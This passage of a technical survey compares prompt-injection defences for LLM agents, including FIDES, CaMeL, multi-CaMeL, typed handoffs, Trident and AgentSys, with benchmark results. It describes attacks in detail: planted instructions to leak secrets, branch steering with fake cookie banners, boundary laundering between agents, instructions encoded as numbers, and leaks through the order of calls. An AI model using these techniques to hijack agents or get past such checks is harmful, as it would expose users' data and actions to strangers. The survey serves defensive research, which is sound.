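In principle, then, an agent can complete 77 of the 97 tasks without its privileged model reading any untrusted content. That makes AgentDojo a favourable test for this method. An agent that mostly handles bug reports would face many more tasks like those in the last column.

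### What FIDES achieved

With GPT-4o and no policies, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. A stricter planner that hid all tool results and could not inspect them allowed none. With policies on, no injection succeeded against any of the planners. AgentDojo's automatic checks still counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and rejected them. The checks sometimes count a call that a policy blocked, or a message that the policy is designed to allow, as a success.

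Policies alone therefore stopped these attacks. Hiding content behind variables let the agent complete more tasks while the policies were on. The figures below are the percentages of tasks the agent completed with GPT-4o without an attack.

| Workplace | Basic planner, no policies | Basic planner with policies | FIDES with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
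| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues describe the difference between the last two averages, about eight percentage points, as 8% more tasks. With o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the advantage was 16%. FIDES did worse than the basic planner on travel for two reasons. Many travel tools were allowed to run in untrusted contexts, so the basic planner lost nothing by reading everything, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. Switching to o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

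The result of zero successful attacks against FIDES depends partly on how the researchers labeled the fields. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so every attack arrived in a field already labeled untrusted. A developer who labels a real mailbox doesn't have a list of future attacks to work from.

Hiding content can also lead a model to act on too little information. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but the subject of the relevant transaction was hidden. GPT-4o judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's subject. This violated no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed.

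Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES on 20 May in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Its demonstration uses an agent that sorts bug reports and can also read and write files and post public comments. A planted instruction tells the agent to read a file of secrets and publish the contents. FIDES hides untrusted results by default, but the demonstration turns this off and relies on policies. The hijacked model reads the secret file, and a policy then blocks the public comment because the context contains private data. This version treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it, so one omission can let a stranger's text into the main context unhidden.

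### What a hijacked reader can still change

An attacker who controls the quarantined model can change any value it returns. In the summary task, one of the three emails could contain an instruction to return an empty summary, and the agent would send that to the user's colleague. A policy could require the message body to be trusted, but it would also block legitimate summaries, because they are labeled untrusted too.

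Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it only altered text, without changing the agent's actions or breaking confidentiality. This definition is sensible for measuring hijacked actions, but a score of zero doesn't show that the summaries were accurate.

Untrusted text can also affect which part of a plan runs. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it writes branches for situations that may arise, such as a cookie consent banner. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance without this protection.

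An attacker can place a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The quarantined vision model reports the banner's position, and the program clicks it, which opens the attacker's website. The attacker hasn't added an instruction, because the program already included a step for clicking cookie banners. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies do little to prevent it, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's underlying code and asking a second vision model, and they devised attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each check.

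An attacker gets at most one bit of influence for each yes-or-no condition that a run tests on untrusted data, so the number of branches limits what the attacker can choose. The privileged model wrote every path, so the attacker can't add a wholly new action, but a path that includes clicking wherever the quarantined model points can still do a great deal of harm.

### What the order of calls reveals

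An agent's choice of actions can leak a secret even if no action contains it. Suppose an agent has stored two public web pages in variables. It reads a confidential file about whether a merger will go ahead, then posts both pages to a public channel in an order that depends on the answer. A confidentiality policy that checks only the content of each post allows both, because the pages are public. Anyone who sees the posts and knows how the agent chose the order learns whether the merger will go ahead.

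FIDES doesn't claim to prevent this. Costa and colleagues claim a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of data but ignores what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two states of the data agree on everything public, and let g be the effect of one particular sequence of steps on the data. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every sequence the agent can carry out,

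if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

Under the definition, a fixed sequence of actions passes if changing the secret would not change the public result. Posting the first page and then the second passes, as does posting them in reverse, because in each case the public result is the same whatever the confidential file contains. The agent would fail under noninterference, which compares its entire behaviour, including which order it chose.

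Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for this purpose because it would effectively forbid the agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading a secret. Their formal result treats the language model as deterministic and leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

HIDE reduces the danger but doesn't close the channel. In the AgentDojo tests, FIDES hid data because it was untrusted but left trusted secrets visible to the privileged model, so the order of the model's calls could depend on those secrets. But as long as untrusted text stays hidden from the model, its author can't instruct the model to encode a secret in that order.

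Refusals can leak information too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a Dual LLM agent with CaMeL-style tags that handles private notes. If an attacker can see a refused request with its arguments, the arguments can reveal something about the notes. In the plan the paper analyses, showing only which tool the system refused reveals nothing. The paper also finds that tags aren't enough for every plan if they follow data but ignore branches. CaMeL's strict mode tags values according to the branches they depend on, but Garby and colleagues found that its interpreter misses changes on branches the program doesn't take.

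### References between several agents

In many systems, one agent, the orchestrator, gives jobs to others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a system is safe if every agent in it uses CaMeL. The researchers asked an orchestrator to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent would fetch the records, and a notification agent would send the summary. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

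Each of the first two agents correctly kept the database text in a variable and left its program unchanged. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, although nobody had decided to endorse the summary. Its privileged model therefore read the planted instruction and added an email to the agent's program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes between agents.

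The problem extends beyond this example. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that if a system has at least two agents and one untrusted tool, and its agents can put a tool's result into a request to another agent, then some user request will let a stranger alter another agent's plan. Their proof assumes that users can ask for any such combination of calls.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving agent's privileged model can read and a set of named variables that the model can use but not see. In the applicant example, the instruction would be to send the supplied summary to Julie, and a variable would hold the summary. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also sends each variable's capabilities with its value, so the receiving agent can apply its own policies.

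Those restrictions must also apply at every later step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves sending one summary to Alice. If the system turns this approval into a general permission to send email, the mail service can't detect that the user authorised only one message to one person.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides each workplace's tools among several agents. They ran 949 attacked cases for each of five models under each defence. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Boundary laundering accounted for every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents.

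These tests ran without policies on tool arguments, so they measured whether attackers could change the agents' plans, not whether a false address or an altered summary could get through. The guarantee also assumes a strict hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from only one other agent. It doesn't cover agents that share memory or write to each other freely. Because multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, it inherits the gap in how that interpreter tracks branches.

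The additional restriction reduced task completion only slightly once the agents were already using CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL agents completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average than unprotected ones, and multi-CaMeL reduced completion by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output format, because a model can't write a program to process a result it will never see without knowing the format.

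Most of the remaining failures also came from planning before seeing the data. Some tasks turned out to need a step that the program didn't include. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead. The requesting agent then used the wrong data, because its privileged model never saw the reply and its program didn't check the dates.

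## Restricting the answer to fixed types and choices

Opaque variables don't help when the agent's next step depends on what the text says, as when it fixes a bug that a stranger reported. The privileged model can handle such tasks if it reads a short answer about the text in a form that can't contain the attacker's own words, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list.

A schema is a fixed description of the fields in a handoff and the values each field may take. For the report about crashing exports, a schema might have a yes-or-no field for whether the program crashes, a severity from 1 to 5, and one of the program's ten components. The handoff then has 2 × 5 × 10 = 100 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information, whatever the stranger wrote.

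### How software enforces a schema

The harness has to enforce the schema, because a hostile page can contain instructions for the quarantined model to ignore it. The harness can check the finished reply and discard anything that doesn't fit, as the three-word reader does. Alternatively, it can use constrained decoding, which restricts the reply while the model is producing it. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software rules out the tokens that can't lead to a reply that fits the schema and picks from the rest. If the schema permits only "yes" and "no", the model can't produce any other word.

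*SPA* (2026) describes an agent that works this way. Its planner writes each question for the quarantined model, and the service that runs that model constrains the reply to the schema for that step. The quarantined model's instructions also tell it to report failure explicitly if the schema has a value for failure. Without such a value, constrained decoding forces the model to answer even when the text doesn't contain the answer, and the privileged model can't tell a guess from an answer found in the text.

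### Labels that include a type

Costa and colleagues built types into the labels that FIDES attaches to data. They order the types by how much information each can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A bool is a yes-or-no value, an enum is a choice from a fixed list, and a string is free text. A full label is a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the security label and μ is the type. Joining two labels joins each part separately:

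(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

If the quarantined model extracts a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email, FIDES labels the answer as an untrusted bool. A policy can still let the agent take a consequential action after reading the bool, because its type limits the email author's influence to one bit. The same policy can refuse the action if the agent has read an untrusted string.

Costa and colleagues illustrate this with a request to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. The agent stores the emails in a variable, asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and reads the yes or no. If the answer is yes, the agent asks for the event's details, stores them in a second variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without ever reading it. A stranger who sends one of the emails can therefore control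 whether an event is created and what it contains, but can't give the agent a different task.

These labels don't record how many answers a context has read. Joining bool with bool gives bool, so a context that has read twenty yes-or-no answers has the same type label as one that has read a single answer, even though it may have taken in 20 bits. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need it, so the scores for FIDES don't measure how well typed answers work.

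### Type-directed privilege separation

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In their design, the privileged agent may read four types of value from the quarantined agent: integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), booleans, and choices from a list of strings that the developer has vetted. A handoff can combine several values in an object or a short array (a list), provided that every item has a permitted type. Free text can pass only as an opaque variable. The design does not restrict what the quarantined agent may read from the privileged agent.

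Jacob and colleagues built an ordinary agent and a defended one for each of three tasks.

| Task | Model | Utility, ordinary | Utility, defended | Attack success, ordinary | Attack success, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping agent searches WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, for a product that matches a request. For each customer review, the quarantined model returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. A single review can therefore produce only 11 × 11 = 121 different pairs of scores, or 6.9 bits, and taking the median reduces its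 effect further when there are many other reviews. The planted review said the right product was a banned substance and told the agent to leave the page.

The gain of 0.6 percentage points is three of the 500 shopping requests, so the result is better read as no loss than as an improvement. The defence also covers only reviews. The rest of the product page still reaches the privileged agent as text, and a dishonest seller could put instructions there.

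The scheduling agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots. It also puts the meeting's description in an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the times with the user's calendar, then either books the meeting or proposes other times, which a separate model turns into an email. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar, and the ordinary agent disclosed private event details in 63 of 100 conversations.

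Even this list of time slots can carry a fair amount of information. A week with nine slots a day has 63 in total, so if the list can include any combination of them, it can carry 63 bits. The researchers counted a leak only if an email contained a marker phrase from the event descriptions. A stranger could still find out when the user is busy by suggesting one time after another and noting which are refused, although any scheduling assistant reveals some of that.

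### What the bug-fixing agent loses

Bug fixing needs a more elaborate handoff. The quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the code and fills in these fields:

- the category of the bug, from a list of 52, such as "off-by-one bug" or "race condition";
- the scope of the fix, which is small, spread over several places or complex;
- an array of code regions, each with a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles, such as "region suspected to contain the bug".

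Software then replaces each file number with the file's path, using a list that it made before the run.

Next, a planner that hasn't read the report uses the handoff to explore a clean copy of the code and write three repair plans in prose. A quarantined judge, which has read the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent receives the original handoff and the chosen plan, and edits another clean copy.

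A model that hasn't read the report writes the plans, so the judge can draw on the whole report while passing on only log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. An attacker can still influence the plans through the handoff, which the planner relies on. But the handoff is all the planner learns about the report, so the plans don't add to the capacity.

The researchers tested both agents on 180 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark made from real reports about open-source software. The ordinary agent fixed 123 and the defended one fixed 81. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the natural-language context in bug reports, which the schema discards. For example, the handoff for the report about accented file names can point to the export function and select "improper handling of character sets/Unicode", but it has no field for what the stranger expected to happen. An agent could therefore make the wrong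 fix, such as stopping the crash by deleting the accents from the file name, and still satisfy every field.

They consider 45.0% substantial, and note that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 48.0% on the same benchmark without protection. That is a reasonable defence of the method, though a developer using GPT-5.2 would lose about a third of the fixes it could otherwise make. Designing the schema also took considerable testing, for which they set aside 52 other bugs.

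### How much the bug-fixing handoff can carry

The capacity of this schema depends on the size of the project and the length of the array. Suppose the project has 5,000 files of 1,000 lines each, and the handoff contains ten code regions.

| Part of the handoff | Possible values | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File | 5,000 | 12.3 |
| Role | 8 | 3.0 |
| First line | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Last line | 1,000 | 10.0 |
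| One region | 40 billion | 35.2 |
| Ten regions | (40 billion)¹⁰ | 352.2 |
| Category | 52 | 5.7 |
| Scope | 3 | 1.6 |
| Choice of plan | 3 | 1.6 |
| Everything together | | 361.1 |

Requiring the last line to come after the first would remove about one bit per region. At eight bits per character, the ten regions could hold about 44 characters of ordinary English text.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, tested short prose in place of types. An agent that has read the bug report sends hints of up to 100 characters to an agent that can edit the code. The first agent sees what the second has done so far, so each hint needs to include only what is missing. On 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 fixed 62.5% with these hints and 61.2% with no defence. When the editing agent received nothing from the report, it fixed none. The two papers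 used different selections of bugs, but the gap between their results is wide enough to suggest that a sentence is much more useful to a bug fixer than a list of line numbers.

Prose is also more useful to an attacker. One hint of 100 printable characters carries up to 657 bits, and the agent can receive a new one at every step. None of the standard attacks succeeded, so Hu and colleagues used an automated attacker to write malicious hints that fit the limit. They then planted an instruction telling the first agent to copy a hint word for word, which it did every time in a separate test. Even with a detector screening the hints, the editing agent carried out the attacker's goal in 11 of 232 runs, or 4.7%. Shorter hints were safer but less useful.

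### Whether numbers can carry an instruction

Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer can't represent an instruction, because an instruction requires some free text. Iskhakov (2025), the chief technology officer of a company that sells security software for agents, makes the same claim in the post *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*: "Numbers can't contain instructions!"

Numbers can carry an instruction, because computers store all text as numbers. In the standard encoding for English characters, 97, 100, 100 spells "add". The request "add user eve99 to the release list" has 34 characters, so it would fit in ten code regions. If the schema doesn't limit the size of an integer, a single number with 106 digits can carry as much as those ten regions. Looking up a file number in a list catches values that are out of range, but a line number with a hundred digits could pass unless the schema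 or the harness sets a maximum.

Even if an encoded message fits, the privileged model would have to recognize that the numbers encode text, decode them and then obey the result. Its context contains no instruction to do so. It sees file paths and line ranges with labels, which are normal input for fixing a bug, and an encoded message would look like a list of odd places in the code. Jacob and colleagues keep arrays short specifically to prevent decoding attacks, so they evidently consider the danger real. Their experiments don't test it, though, because all their planted instructions were plain sentences.

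The claim is therefore too strong in principle, but it is probably close to true for a few bounded numbers in labelled fields. It is less safe to rely on for a long array of unlabelled integers, especially if the privileged model's task involves decoding data.

A related problem is that developers vet strings one at a time. Once software turns file numbers into paths, an attacker who controls the handoff can choose ten names, in any order, from a vocabulary of 5,000. Each name may be harmless, but the sequence can form a phrase that nobody checked.

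A model can read ordinary words without decoding them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest that a coding agent could read outside documentation only as a formal description of the available functions, with method names of at most 30 characters. They think an injection is unlikely to survive this. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title, doubts their claim and offers the name `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which spells out a command that deletes files. A 30-character name made of letters, digits and underscores carries at most 179 bits, about half as much as the ten code regions, but it is more dangerous because the privileged model reads it as language.

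### Fields that hold free text

A strict format doesn't restrict much if one of its fields is a string. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a schema for emails with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and a list of action items. The summary and the action items can hold almost anything. They tested the schema on 649 attacks that had made a single GPT-5-mini agent send an unauthorised email.

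| Defence | Successful attacks | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 649 | 100% |
| Structured format, one agent | 92 | 14.18% |
| Separate reading and sending agents, no structured format | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

Most of the protection came from keeping the tool that sends email away from the agent that reads it. Cheng and Tsao found that, with both defences in place, 63.7% of the injections still leaked into the structured summaries. The sending agent didn't act on any of them, perhaps because the summaries had lost the persuasive framing of the originals. But the attackers had written these emails to fool a single agent. Cheng and Tsao didn't test attacks designed to survive summarising, which could reach the sending agent through the same leak.

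Commercial products can have the same gap. One option in Archestra's *Guardrails* has a second agent do a risky read and reply in a strict format that the main agent chose. The main agent then keeps its trusted status. The documentation states that injected instructions can't reach the main agent this way, but that is safe to assume only if the format has no free-text fields.

### Who writes the options

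The schema has to come from a context that hasn't read the untrusted text. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an assistant recommends products by reducing each customer review to fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". Users may not think of the right categories, so the paper suggests asking a language model to propose some. This is safe if the model works from the product type alone. If it reads the reviews first, a reviewer can write an instruction that becomes a category name, which the recommending model will then read.

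Published attacks on structured output rely on the attacker controlling the schema. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) describes one in which the prompt looks harmless but the list of permitted values contains the harmful request. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) studies attackers who supply the grammar of a programming language, which forces the model to reply in code. In both cases the attacker is the person calling the model and wants it to produce something it would normally refuse. A stranger who only files a bug report can't set the schema. But the attacks show that text in a schema, like text in a prompt, can steer a model, and that a constraint can prevent a model from refusing.

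An agent can still write new schemas while it works if it has read only bounded answers, since the untrusted text can then affect its choice of questions only through those answers. *Trident* (2026) describes such an agent and adds a check in which ordinary software inspects the range of every proposed field and rejects any schema that would let text copied from the source reach the planner.

### Asking many small questions

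Developers cannot foresee every question a task will raise, so in Iskhakov's solution the main agent writes the questions as it works. Each question has numbered options, and the quarantined model replies with a number. The main agent keeps asking until it has enough information to act.

Iskhakov tried this on a bug report that contained a visible note about a typo and a hidden instruction to publish the company's secrets. The main agent asked whether the report contained a request, which of five types it was, whether it mentioned specific files and whether it was urgent. The agent learned that someone wanted a non-urgent documentation change involving particular files, and it never saw the hidden instruction. If each yes-or-no question allowed only two answers, the exchange had 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible outcomes, or 5.3 bits.

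But the agent doesn't yet know which file contains the typo. Thirteen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one file among 5,000, and a hijacked quarantined model can steer that search to any file. Finding the line and the misspelled word would take more questions. Iskhakov keeps names and identifiers outside the agent's context until the final response and, when questioning fails, asks the user to decide. The post describes such failures as rare but gives no figures.

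*Trident* limits the total with a budget, which solves the counting problem in FIDES's labels. Before a task starts, an administrator sets an influence budget of β bits. Each answer costs the logarithm of the number of values its schema allows, whichever value comes back:

- a yes-or-no answer costs 1 bit;
- a choice among n candidates costs log₂(n + 1), because "none" is also possible;
- a count from 0 to N costs log₂(N + 1).

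The length of a list, the presence of an optional field and the order of items also use up bits unless the schema fixes them or the software hides them. A second budget, σ, covers feedback that could depend on hidden data, such as a failed query or a refused tool call, each of which uses one bit. Free text uses no bits because the planner receives only an opaque variable.

If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices are fixed, an attacker can produce at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of proposals, replies and calls. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer. If both budgets are zero, untrusted text has no effect on the plan, which is noninterference.

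They also built ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks that require an agent to read untrusted data. Trident completed between 54% and 74% of them under attack, depending on the model, and averaged more than any other defence they tested, including CaMeL and FIDES. They set the budgets for these runs too high to run out, so the completion rates don't reflect tasks that would fail under a tight budget.

### Patterns for whole applications

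Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current language models. They recommend building agents for particular applications and describe six patterns, which differ in what information from untrusted text reaches the model that takes actions.

| Pattern | What the acting model learns | What an attacker can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
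| Action selector | Nothing; it picks from preset actions and never sees the results | Nothing about the choice of action |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results, but only after it has fixed the list of calls | The contents of those calls, such as an email's body |
| Map-reduce | One restricted answer about each document | How the agent treats the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | Variable names or restricted answers | The values in the variables |
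| Code, then execute | Nothing before it has written the program | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Whatever remains after the system removes the original text | Whatever remains |

Context minimisation is the hardest to assess. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database query, and the system deletes the request before the chatbot writes its reply. But a model that had read the request wrote the query, so the protection depends on how much information the query can carry.

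A medical chatbot in the same paper makes this clearer. A patient describes some symptoms, a model summarises them, a doctor or a database supplies a diagnosis, and the model explains it to the patient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three versions:

1. The system deletes the patient's message but keeps the summary. An injection can survive in the summary.
2. The system deletes the summary too, so only the diagnosis remains. The model then can't respond to anything the patient said.
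3. The system keeps the summary but allows only structured fields without open-ended text.

The third version keeps most of the usefulness if a rigid format can describe the symptoms. All three still let a patient influence the diagnosis by changing which symptoms the doctor or database sees.

### Answers that are permitted but false

Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model. For example, an agent collecting this month's invoices asks one isolated model per file whether the file is an invoice, then emails the files that received a yes. A malicious file can cause its own model to answer yes, which adds the file to the email, but it can't affect the answers about other files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could have got a file into the email anyway by submitting a real invoice.

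This comparison is a good way to judge a false answer. If a hijacked reader can do no more than an ordinary lie could, the injection gains the attacker nothing. For example, a job applicant who makes the reader report thirty years of experience could also have claimed thirty years in the CV. But the lie may be easier to hide in an injection, because white text on a white page can change the reported number without a person who opens the CV noticing it.

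A bug report can mislead the defended agent in the same way. Suppose the stranger wants the company to weaken a security check. The report could lead the quarantined agent to select "improper or missing input validation", point to the lines containing the check and label them "region that may need modification to complete the fix". All of these values are allowed, and none is an instruction. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they consider and acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent deception, so the attack success rate of 0% doesn't cover this case. The privileged agent may still discover the lie by reading the code and running tests, but a schema doesn't make it suspicious.

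A stronger remedy is to take the value that matters from a trusted source and use the untrusted text only to select it. *Trident* gives the example of a request to handle a caterer's email that contains an invoice and a line, added by an attacker, giving new bank details. The planner asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors on file sent it. The two answers carry 1 + log₂ 3 = 2.58 bits. The account number then comes from the company's own vendor record, and the policy refuses any account number taken from the email. No trusted record contains the amount, so it comes from the email, but the planner never sees it and the policy caps it at $5,000. Unless the user approves something further, the worst the attacker can do with the payment is send up to $5,000, once, to a vendor the company already uses.

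## Reading in a disposable context and recovering a clean one

A schema limits what comes back from untrusted text, but a model must still read the text to fill in the schema. If the agent that acts also does the reading, the text enters its context before the schema can limit anything. The harness can instead open a separate context for the reading, keep the short answer and discard everything else. An agent that has already read the text in its main context has fewer options, because its own later messages are tainted too.

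### How long an injected instruction stays active

In an ordinary agent loop, an injected instruction stays in the history until the task ends. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects an undefended agent on AgentDojo, grouping runs by the number of tool calls and by which call first returned the injected text. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Tool calls in the run | Injected in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
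| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15.9 | 0 | | |
| 3 | 40.3 | 35.0 | 0 | |
| 4 | 60.5 | 15.4 | 5.9 | 0 |

Wen and colleagues attribute the pattern to persistence. The model rereads the instruction before every later decision, so an early injection has more chances to work. The zero at the end of each row is expected, since an instruction that arrives with the last result has no later call to hijack.

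Repeated chances alone would have a smaller effect, though. If each remaining call in a four-call run gave the injected instruction an independent 5.9% chance of success, it would succeed about 11% of the time starting from the second round and 17% from the first, far below the measured 60.5%. The difference is probably due in part to early and late injections occurring in different tasks. A cleaner experiment would delete the injected text after one decision and count how many attacks still succeeded.

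### A worker for each tool result

AgentSys, the system that the paper introduces, never puts a raw tool result into the main agent's context. With the bug report about accented file names, it would work like this:

1. The main agent asks for the report and, in the same call, lists the fields it wants and their types, such as a yes-or-no `crashes` and a string `component`.
2. The harness fetches the report and gives it to a new worker context, along with the field list and a short record of earlier tool calls. The worker doesn't receive the maintainer's request or the main conversation.
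3. The worker returns the filled-in fields. The harness adds them to the main context and discards the worker's.

The main agent writes the list of fields before it sees any output, so the report can't influence which fields the agent asks for. Wen and colleagues describe the returned values as schema-validated, but their check requires only that the reply parse as a JSON object (a standard text format for named fields), so the worker can depart from the list. String fields can also carry an attacker's words, as in the paper's example of a name field that holds "Alice" followed by an instruction. The strength of the protection therefore has to be measured, whereas a closed schema would set a fixed limit on what the worker can return.

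A worker can call further tools, and each of those calls gets its own nested worker. Before a worker does anything with side effects, such as sending a message or changing a file, a second model decides whether the call fits the user's request. This validator doesn't see raw tool results, but an attacker's text can still reach it through the arguments of the proposed call, which a hijacked worker may have written. If the validator rejects the call, another model deletes whatever looks like an instruction from the raw result and the worker starts again, up to a fixed number of tries.

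### What isolation achieves on its own

Wen and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and tested each version on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini. The figures are percentages.

| Version | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 63.54 | 48.27 | 30.66 |
| Isolated workers only | 56.10 | 52.61 | 2.19 |
| Validator and cleaning, no isolation | 62.49 | 50.19 | 8.62 |
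| Isolation and validator, no cleaning | 57.66 | 52.53 | 1.54 |
| Isolation, with every result cleaned | 50.85 | 53.16 | 0.18 |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36 | 52.87 | 0.78 |
| CaMeL | 29.97 | 33.39 | 0 |

Isolation alone removes more than nine tenths of the successful attacks but lowers utility by about seven points. The full system recovers those points, which is harder to explain, since a validator can only refuse calls and there was no attack to recover from. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so a difference of this size comes from only a handful of them.

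The paper also argues that a shorter main context helps the agent think on long tasks, and reports that an undefended agent's utility falls from 44.46% on short tasks to 19.08% on long ones. Each figure is weighted by its group's share of the tasks, so the two add up to the overall 63.54% and aren't completion rates. The apparent fall therefore partly reflects how many tasks are in each group. Systems can still be compared fairly within a group. AgentSys scores 4.7 points below the undefended agent on short tasks and 5.5 points above it on long ones, which gives some support to the argument. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent and about half as many as CaMeL.

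CaMeL let no attack through but completed only 30% of the tasks, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its rigid plans. The choice of model must matter as well, since CaMeL needs its model to write a correct program in advance and GPT-4o-mini is small. In tests of CaMeL's multi-agent version, stronger models lost much less performance. CaMeL's zero attack rate follows from a design that keeps untrusted text away from the planning model, whereas the 0.78% for AgentSys is how often one standard attack got through.

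Attacks written for AgentSys succeeded more often. One told the worker to add an extra field containing the attacker's message to any dictionary it had to produce. A strict schema would reject the extra field, but AgentSys's check accepts it. That attack succeeded 1.43% of the time, and an automated attacker that refined its wording after each failure reached 2.06%. Both figures are averages that weight the four workplaces equally. In banking alone, the automated attacker succeeded 6.94% of the time.

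### Why accumulating taint leaves an agent stuck

AgentSys isolates every tool result, even when it doesn't need to. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that opens a separate context only when reading something would make it lose permissions it still needs. Iskhakov, who proposed asking many small numbered questions, co-wrote the paper.

In APPA a label has two parts, the set R of people who may see the data and a trust level t, such as "trusted" or "suspicious". When the context takes in new data, the harness keeps only the readers common to both labels and the lower of the two trust levels:

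(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

As with the labels in FIDES, further reading can never undo a restriction. Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that the label can fall only a limited number of times. With five possible readers and two trust levels, the limit is six. After that the agent can continue indefinitely, but possibly with very few permitted actions.

An agent that reads a public bug report early in a long job can therefore lose the ability to write to internal systems for the rest of it. If the harness only blocks calls, the agent can only retry or give up. APPA instead searches for a registered way past the block. Depending on the rule that failed, this may mean completing a required earlier step, getting approval for that one call, replacing the data with a cleaned version, or doing the reading in a child branch.

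### A child branch that absorbs the taint

A child branch starts with a copy of the parent's conversation and the parent's current label. Everything the child reads lowers the child's label but not the parent's. Copying the label protects secrets the parent has already read. If the parent has read a payroll file, a child that inherited the conversation but started with an unrestricted label could publish the file's contents.

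APPA's child starts with whatever its parent had read, while AgentSys's workers start almost empty. The inherited context should help the child read selectively, but a page that hijacks the child also gains access to that context. The harness has to rely on the child's label to stop the child from sending that material out.

A child can end in three ways. If the agent abandons it, nothing reaches the parent. If it returns an ordinary value v, the parent's new label is

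L′ = L ∧ label(v),

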